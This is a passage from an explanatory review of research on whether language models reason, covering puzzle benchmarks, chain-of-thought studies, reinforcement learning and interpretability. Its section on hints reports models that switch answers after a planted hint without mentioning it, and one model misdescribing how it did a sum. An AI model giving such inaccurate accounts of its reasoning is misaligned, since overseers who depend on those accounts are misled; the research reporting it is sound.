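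The reason is probably that a boat that holds four allows a simple routine, in which one pair stays in the boat and takes the others across a pair at a time. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, no such routine works and the solver has to search. This suggests that River Crossing was hard more because of the need to search than because of the number of moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all of the programs worked. According to The Decoder, he later said his comment, which Claude Opus had largely written, was a joke full of errors. Others made the same point seriously. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, argued that a model that can explain the puzzle and write a program for it has a functional understanding of it. Apple replied that such programs are probably in the training data. That is a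 good reason not to give a model much credit for a textbook program, or to treat errors in writing out hundreds of moves by hand as proof that it can't reason. Apple gave no human results for comparison.

Tools can also help a model find its own mistakes. Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini, a small reasoning model, a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and let it run Python code. When its first plan failed in its own simulation, it dropped that plan and found one that worked. GPT-4o had the same tool but used it to carry out a faulty plan without noticing the fault.

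### Carrying out a known plan

If the models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, their trouble was in carrying out the method. Sinha and colleagues studied execution separately, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt gives a number for each of several common words, such as 12 for "house" and −5 for "river". The model then receives one word at a time and has to keep a running total of their numbers.

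Most of the models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without a chain of thought, was less than 50% likely to still be right after 15 words. Its error rate rose with each further stretch of the task. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier answers, the models made more new errors, presumably because they had learned to continue a text in the way it had begun. Larger models had the same weakness, but the reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not.

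The team also tested how many words a model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without self-correction, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. But addition is more forgiving than the Tower of Hanoi, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. A model that got one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes. To prevent this, the system asked the model for one move at a time, showed it only the current position, and sampled answers repeatedly until one led the others by enough votes. Ordinary software kept track of everything else, so the result is better evidence of how to make a model reliable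 than of how well it can plan.

Voting works only if the errors are scattered. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and found that the models were almost always right in most positions but wrong more than half the time in a few. In those few, a vote confirms the mistake. With voting alone, o4-mini never solved the puzzle with 13 checkers a side, which takes 195 moves. It solved it in 76% of attempts when it was made to work out eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed.

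The hard positions also differed from model to model. This looks more like gaps in what each model had learned than random errors by a solver applying one rule throughout. Looking ahead helped because a wrong move tends to cause a visible contradiction a few moves later.

### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. The strongest models generally solved harder versions than the others, but every model eventually failed on most of the puzzles. Four of the six failed even the easiest Sudokus, perhaps partly because any formatting error counted as a failure.

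Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. Their own formula undermines this for the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a solver with a perfect method and a small, constant chance of error on each move would also go from mostly right to mostly wrong with only a few more disks.

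Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem. He works for the company that makes them, and the article gives no test results to support this. No one seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model. His claim is plausible, given how much the newest models have improved at planning tasks and research mathematics, and it would be easy to test.

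Tal Linzen, whose laboratory at New York University published findings similar to Apple's, told the magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Kambhampati thinks Apple exposed the models' "inference horizon", the limit on how many steps they had learned to follow in training. He thinks newer models can follow more steps, though the gains are uneven, and mostly still haven't learned the algorithms. The horizon alone doesn't show that they haven't learned them, since people who know an algorithm also lose track eventually. The hard positions in Checker Jumping are better evidence for his view. Pushkin and Abbé found that GPT-5.2 had trouble with such positions too, though they ran it at a low reasoning setting.

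## Whether the written reasoning steps do the work

The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before its answer often reads like a person's working, with false starts, checks and the occasional "aha", but the model did not necessarily reach its answer by following these steps. Steps can improve a model's answers without describing how it reached them, and some may have no effect on the answer at all. Similarly, a pupil might find the answer in the back of the book and then write plausible working above it, though the working neither led to the answer nor shows where it came from.

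### From a prompt to a training method

In 2022, users asked for a chain of thought in the prompt, often with worked examples for the model to imitate. Since o1, the term has covered text that models learn to write in training. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe this change of meaning and argue that the term is now misleading. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so a chain with a serious mistake earns the same reward as a sound one if both end in the right answer.

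The written steps are readable partly because developers train models to make them so. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero, which learned to write its steps through reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in them. For R1, DeepSeek added training data chosen to make the steps easier to read.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the written steps improve answers, but they disagree about why. The text may hold intermediate results that the model needs, as in the theorems on written steps. Or the words may hardly matter, and the model may benefit because each extra token gives it another round of computation before it answers.

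### Dots in place of words

Researchers can test these explanations by replacing the steps with meaningless text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used strings of dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with the dots than when they answered immediately.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, New York University, 2024) showed that a transformer can nevertheless learn to use dots. The team trained a model with only 34 million weights to say whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in zero. The numbers 27, 41 and 42 qualify, because 2 + 4 + 4 and 7 + 1 + 2 both equal 10. On lists of 12 numbers, the model scored 100% when it could write dots first and 66%, close to guessing, when it couldn't.

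The dots helped only after unusual training. Half of the training examples had written solutions consisting of separate sums that the network could calculate in parallel. When the steps in the written solutions built on earlier ones, as people's usually do, the model almost never learned to use the dots. Even with dots, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, so if the usual conjecture is right, dots cannot replace written steps for tasks such as tracking a long list of cup swaps.

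Large models have since begun to benefit from meaningless text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). They put dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer, and included a few examples in the same format. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" rose from 54% to 72%. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 improved much less, from 21% to 24%, when it had to recall two facts and add them.

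The team could often read the missing steps from the network's internal states. When DeepSeek V3 wrote ordinary steps for the equations, each intermediate value became readable in the network just before the model wrote it. So the dots hid a real calculation, and the ordinary steps matched the network's computation fairly well, at least on these simple problems.

### Training on the wrong steps

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University went further and trained models on steps that belonged to other problems. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search method called A* finds a shortest path through a maze and can print a record of every cell it examines. The researchers trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each followed by this record and then the path. For a second set of models,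 they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a different one. These are the percentages of new mazes solved:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No steps | Correct steps | Steps from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10 | 80 | 83 |
| Without loops | Longer corridors | 0 | 54 | 53 |
| With loops | Same kind | – | 56 | 89 |
| With loops | Open caves | – | 62 | 95 |

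The irrelevant steps helped as much as the correct ones, and sometimes far more. A program also checked whether the records of steps that the models wrote were valid. For the model trained on correct steps and mazes without loops, 98% of its right answers on similar mazes followed a valid record. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer records than any in training, the share fell to 52%. Another model was trained on correct steps and mazes with loops. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of its right answers that followed a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

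These results show that steps can help a model without making sense to a reader, but not that a model trained on relevant steps ignores them. Steps from another maze contain no information about the path, so a model trained on them must learn to find the path by some other computation while it writes, much as the New York model did with its dots. Accuracy was lowest when the training data mixed matching and mismatched records, perhaps because the model could then learn neither to rely on the record nor to do without it.

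Kambhampati and colleagues report similar results for larger, pretrained models. Llama and Qwen models that they trained further on wrong steps paired with right answers did better at question answering than models trained on correct steps. The length of the written steps is also a poor guide to how hard a problem is. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long sequences of steps for an empty grid, where the path was trivial, and failed to solve it. The group's strongest practical warning is that, in an experiment, people who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones when shown the steps.

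### Changing one step at a time

To find out whether a model uses its steps, one can change a step and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this with open reasoning models at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, asked for the answer straight away, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer moved. They then repeated the comparison with all the earlier steps altered too, in case those steps already contained the same information. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

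score = ½(|p₁ − p₀| + |q₁ − q₀|)

p₁ is the probability of the original answer with the step intact, and p₀ is the probability with the step altered. q₁ and q₀ are the same probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they are altered, the step's score is 0.11.

Many steps scored 0.005 or less, meaning they changed the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On the MATH competition problems, these made up nearly 30% of the steps for Nemotron3-Super-120B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. A smaller Nemotron model trained on such shortened chains used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732 and still got 88% right.

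Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined the models' accuracy, so the finding doesn't mean that the steps are for show, although people often describe it that way. The answer evidently depended on some of the steps, but the chains also contained a good deal of other text. The same would be true of most mathematicians' notebooks, which contain checks and repeated calculations that someone could remove without affecting the result. A low score also doesn't distinguish a step that the model ignored from one that confirmed what it had already worked out. Current models find most MATH problems easy, so they may need fewer of their steps there than on harder problems.

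### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model then switches to C, they check whether its steps mention the professor. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

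In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version of the test with 12 reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 70% of the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the written steps included an acknowledgement of the hint. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79% when the hint was a leaked answer key, but 36% when the model was told that it had chosen the hinted option before.

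The exact rates deserve little weight. R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate, and Young thinks this is partly because the new hints were more explicit. The rates also depended on how acknowledgment was judged. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged its steps, but 99% when a combination of keyword matching and other language models did. Both studies still show that reasoning models sometimes leave out something that changed their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this with ordinary questions too, though less often in reasoning models than in others.

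Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain can leave something out without being false. No short text can list everything that affected a computation spread over billions of weights. They generated many chains for the same question, mostly with models of 3 to 8 billion weights. With Gemma, a small Google model, at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor close to 90% of the time. But extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in hidden-looking metadata or marked with black squares, so incompleteness doesn't explain every omission. Users also normally see only one chain, which may omit the hint even when another would mention it.

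A model's failure to mention a hint it used is weak evidence that it does not reason. People reason, but they often give a poor account of why they chose something. In an experiment described by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers comparing identical stockings favoured the pair on the far right, and virtually all of them denied that its position had influenced them. A multiple-choice question that a model could answer without any written steps also differs from a long calculation. Brauer and colleagues cite an argument by Emmons and colleagues that it is hard for models to hide what they are doing when a task requires the written steps.

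### The "mirage" study

Another group at Arizona State studied whether the reasoning steps carry over to unfamiliar problems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) used a language model trained from scratch on simple operations on letters, so that the researchers knew exactly what its training data contained. One operation was an alphabet shift like the one in the cipher test given to GPT-4. Another moved the letters within a word, so that APPLE became EAPPL.

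The model did well on problems like those in its training and failed quickly on others. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, a model trained on four-letter words added or dropped letters when given words of three or five letters. It also failed when the test used a different operation from the one it had learned, or when the researchers put stray symbols in front of the word. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" beyond the training data.

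This is convincing for the model in question, but that model had little chance to learn anything more general. A system that has seen only four-letter words has no evidence about how the rule works for five-letter words, whereas a large model has seen words of every length and thousands of kinds of rule. The study's example from a commercial model is also out of date. Gemini had worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal one, but The Decoder's reporter found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the question right.

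### Approximate retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval would explain many of these results. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, described a language model as a vast, unreliable memory that reconstructs plausible text word by word instead of looking up stored passages. On his account, a chain of thought works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. For a task T, some extra text A makes a correct solution more likely:

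P(solution | T + A) > P(solution | T)

Reinforcement learning teaches the model to produce suitable intermediate text, which need not mean anything to a person. Bubeck, by contrast, thinks the model reasons in its chain of thought as a person would.

If Kambhampati is right, nonsense steps should often work as well as sound ones, and models should do best where training supplied many checkable examples, as in mathematics and programming. They should also fail when a problem looks unfamiliar, even if it has the same structure as familiar ones. If Bubeck is right, changing a necessary step should usually change the answer, and the same methods should work on problems unlike those in training.

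The maze results fit Kambhampati's prediction about nonsense, while the high-scoring steps that Zhao and colleagues found fit Bubeck's prediction. But the best models of 2026 mostly solve planning problems even when the names in them are changed, which is evidence against the strong form of Kambhampati's theory. A weaker form is hard to refute because the formula above is also true of ordinary reasoning. A model asked for the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, will do better once it has written "Chandigarh", because that text is true and relevant and so makes the right answer more likely. To disagree with Bubeck, Kambhampati must also claim that the truth and relevance of the steps seldom matter, which he has shown only for particular models and tasks.

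Most of the evidence for that claim comes from small models. The New York, maze and "mirage" experiments used models that were tiny or trained on a single kind of problem, so they show what a transformer can do, not what the strongest models usually do. Zhao and colleagues, Young, and Brauer and colleagues included open models with hundreds of billions of weights, so their findings are more likely to apply to the strongest models. Outsiders cannot repeat such experiments properly on the leading models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, although Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain itself. Readers can follow the mathematics in the summary, but they can't use it to test which steps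 the model needed.

### What reinforcement learning adds

If reasoning models mainly retrieve, reinforcement learning should make solutions that the base model could already produce more likely, without adding new ones. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If c out of n recorded attempts at a problem were correct, the estimate for that problem is

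pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong.

Training can raise a model's pass@1, the chance that it solves a problem in one attempt, while lowering its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. If training raises the chance to 80% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises to 40% and average pass@128 falls to 50%.

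Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts. To check whether the untrained models had only guessed, the researchers read the steps behind rare successes and found at least one sound solution for five of six very hard competition problems.

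They concluded that the reinforcement learning they studied had made the models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, widened that range. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would also widen it.

Researchers have disputed both the measure Yue and colleagues used and the amount of training they studied. Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that pass@k gives base models too much credit for right answers with faulty steps. When they also required correct steps, reinforcement learning did extend what the models could solve. In the same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on more varied tasks. It solved some problems that its base model never solved,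 however many attempts it was given. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model, using a curriculum, or planned order of training material. So Yue and colleagues' result seems to describe a common effect of short training on small models rather than a limit of reinforcement learning.

The distinction between finding old solutions and learning new ones also becomes less useful as problems get longer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts, so a base model has a solution only if it turns up in a feasible number of attempts. Suppose a proof takes 200 correct choices in a row. A base model that gets each one right half the time would find the proof about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. If training raises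 the chance to 99% per choice, the model finds it in about 13% of attempts. The trained model can then prove a theorem that the base model in practice can't, even though the base model was already likely to make each correct choice.

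## What happens inside the network

A model's answer and its written steps are both output, and quite different computations can produce the same output. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computation itself. Anyone who has a network's weights can record every number it computes while processing a sentence, and can change any of them, but it is hard to work out what billions of numbers mean.

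### Reading the activations and changing them

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text. Millière and Buckner use subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", to explain how to study them. Researchers can record the activations for many sentences and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe is usually right about new sentences, the activations contain that information.

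A network's activations carry a lot of information about the input that has no effect on the output, and even an untrained network's activations carry some. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see how the model's behavior changes. When Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations in 2022, the model got worse at subject-verb agreement. This is evidence that the model used the information, provided that the edit changed nothing else, so careful studies also try random edits of the same size for comparison.

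The same method can explain mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe classifies the subject as plural. If shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, then the network probably made the error because it had represented the subject as plural.

### A board that the network never saw

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so the last few moves are not enough to determine which moves are legal. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The network's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When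 the researchers removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate was only 0.02%, so the network could not have been reproducing memorised games.

A probe could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions switched to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The edit worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, which is hard to explain if the network was only remembering similar games.

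These probes were small neural networks, which left some doubt about whether they were finding the board layout in the model or computing it themselves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of that doubt by showing that a much simpler probe was enough if it was trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game.

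Many researchers call such a representation a world model. The working definition in *MetaOthello* (2026) is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. This is weaker than the everyday idea of a model as something in which one can try things out. Millière and Buckner point out that there is no evidence that the Othello network plays out future moves on its internal board. They also report later work suggesting that the network computes the board using many local, sometimes conflicting rules.

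### Following a variable through a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) describe a clearer case of a general procedure in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a transformer with 38 million weights on short programs containing lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", mixed with irrelevant lines. The network had to find the value of one variable, here z, which could take up to four steps.

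The network learned to follow variable assignments in programs in three stages. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Then it started giving the number on the first or second line, a shortcut that raised its accuracy to 56%. Much later in training, it learned to follow the assignments and got over 99.9% of new programs right.

To see how, the researchers ran a second copy of each program with a different starting number, say 5 instead of 8. They copied the activations at one place in that run into the original run. If the network's output changed to 5, that place must have carried the value. In the example, the value moved from "8" to "b" to "q" and on to the final question, through successively later layers. The researchers also found separate parts of the activations for numbers and for variable names. Swapping the number parts changed the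 answer as expected in 92% of cases, and swapping the name parts did so in 87%.

This procedure works the same way whatever the letters and digits are, as Shea's definition of reasoning requires. But when the answer was on the first line, the network still mostly used its shortcut, and the general mechanism overrode it only where the shortcut would have failed. The evidence is also incomplete. No test program needed more than four steps, and in the four-step programs the researchers could not trace the computation past the second step, although the network's answers were right.

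### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Both of those networks were small and did only one thing. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied similar methods to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Single neurons in such a model usually take part in many unrelated tasks, so the team trained a network that is easier to interpret to imitate part of it. This substitute has 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The team traced how the features affect each other to produce a diagram of how the model may have reached an answer. They then tested the diagram by changing the matching activations in the real model.

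When one prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin" without writing any steps. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The second step still found the right capital for a different state, which would be difficult for a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. The diagram also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step inference.

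The team used rhyming poems to test whether the model plans ahead. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model had not waited until the last word to look for a rhyme. When the team suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a new word at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools failed to detect it.

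In another experiment, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the question used. In these examples, then, the step that finds an opposite did not depend on the particular adjective or the language.

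### Sums without carrying

The strongest evidence for shortcuts comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models, including the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, on problems such as 226 − 68. The models had to give the answer as a single token, with no written steps. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of its accuracy.

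Each of these neurons tended to respond to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180 and made every answer in that range a little more likely. Some others responded when a number was even. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, with less effect on other problems. No single rule gave the answer, but their combined effect usually made the right answer the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

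Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when adding 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the total was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it must end in 5. When asked afterwards how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, but nothing in the traced computation matched that description.

Narrow rules can still give exact answers. Suppose the estimate places the total between 88 and 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the two rules together give the answer, and the method works for any two-digit sum if the estimate is always that precise. It doesn't extend to long numbers, because adding two ten-digit numbers this way would require an estimate within a few units of a total in the billions, which is nearly as hard as doing the sum. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but a model can hardly use it when it must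 produce the whole answer in one token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently.

The model also uses some of the rules outside explicit addition problems. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in academic references too. One cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

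### Taxi routes and planets

A network can also predict well with a wrong model of the world. In Connect 4 on a board with 1,000 rows, nearly every column is open for nearly the whole game, so a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves over 99% of the time without keeping track of anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a version of this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. They proposed a stricter test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position.

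The researchers applied the stricter test to transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But a street map reconstructed from one network's routes contained impossible streets and flyovers. Replacing 1% of the turns at random cut the shortest-route network's valid journeys from 99% to 69%. Language models also did poorly on the test. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people, but it often gave inconsistent answers about what could come next after different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open.

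Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the inside of one of the taxi networks, which had learned from random journeys. This network was behind the map with the flyovers, yet it contained a good map. A probe could reliably identify 99.6% of the intersections. In 200 test cases, the researchers edited the activations to move the taxi to an intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the right turn from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

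Most of the network's mistakes came from losing track of its current position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long journeys, far from the destination, the pattern for the current position becomes weak enough for others to interfere. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the correct position after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. To check whether the network was merely making slips, Vafa and colleagues had added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, and they obtained a much better map than the network's. But the network's errors were not random, because it confused particular places with each other, so the comparison was probably weaker evidence against slips than it seemed.

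This changes the verdict only for the network trained on random journeys. In the one trained on shortest routes, the probe reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections, so the original verdict looks right for that network. The training data made the difference, because shortest routes show few of the ways in which streets connect.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that predicted planets' orbits accurately, even in simulated solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, but its predictions implied a nonsensical law that differed for each sample of data.

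*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the researchers had turned positions into tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own unrelated vector, so the network had to learn which positions were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud in its internal map. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

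Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise in training to make the network less sensitive to its own small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited how far back it could look, it developed a representation of force. The reason is that, over a short interval Δt, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next:

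r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, and GM measures the strength of the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. A network given the whole orbit doesn't need this formula, because it can extend the ellipse. Fitting an ellipse is a general way to predict the path of a single planet, but it doesn't involve forces. A network that hasn't learned the law of gravitation may therefore still have a general method, though perhaps not the one the researchers were looking for. However, Liu and colleagues already knew the answer when they chose the restriction that led to it.

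### General methods made of learned pieces

Millière and Buckner report that Kim and colleagues found a general procedure for syllogisms in language models, which did not depend on what the argument was about, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the network could override it. The two conflict when a valid argument has a false conclusion, as in "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly." This suggests a cause for the bias towards believable conclusions that Lampinen and colleagues had measured in models' behaviour.

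Laura Ruis and colleagues, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), estimated which of five million training documents most influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematical problems, they seldom contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence answers to different problems of the same type, and many showed how to do the calculation, in words or in code. Because the method estimates a document's effect without retraining the model, it provides weaker evidence than a direct intervention. Still, one would expect this pattern if the models had learned methods from their training data, much as students do from worked examples.

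The distinction between "general method" and "recombination" is useful for comparing single procedures, such as column addition and combining an estimate with a last digit, but the evidence from inside networks doesn't support the common use of the terms as rival descriptions of a whole model. The variable-tracking network contained a shortcut and a general procedure at once, and so did Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answered "Austin". A general procedure may also consist of pieces that are narrow on their own. Performance on new problems depends on the range of cases the combined pieces can handle, and on which mechanism determines the answer when they disagree.

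Researchers can seldom say what happens inside a large model. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in these examples, their diagrams capture only a small part of what the model was doing and don't explain the attention patterns that determine which tokens affect which. The team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, and mostly explained how it produced a single word or a line of verse. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because the companies keep the weights private. Explaining how a model produced a research proof would be a much larger task in any case, since the chain of thought behind it can run to many thousands of tokens.

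## Research ideas and papers judged by experts

A program can't check the value of a research proposal the way it can check arithmetic, so researchers ask experts to judge proposals. They don't tell the experts which proposals came from a model, so that the experts' opinions of AI don't affect their scores.

This method is limited because experts agree only moderately. Agreement can be measured by splitting each idea's reviewers at random into two halves, letting one half pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas, and seeing how often the other half agrees. Guessing would give 50%. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found 56% for short proposals. At two leading machine learning conferences, the same measure gives 66% for full papers (NeurIPS 2021) and 72% for papers on language models (ICLR 2024). One reviewer's score is therefore weak evidence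 about an idea. Averages over a hundred reviews are much better evidence because individual preferences mostly cancel out, though averaging does not remove a bias that most reviewers share.

Producing a research idea, carrying it out and judging its worth are separate abilities, so a high score for a proposal is evidence only that a model can produce ideas.

### Ideas from a model and from colleagues

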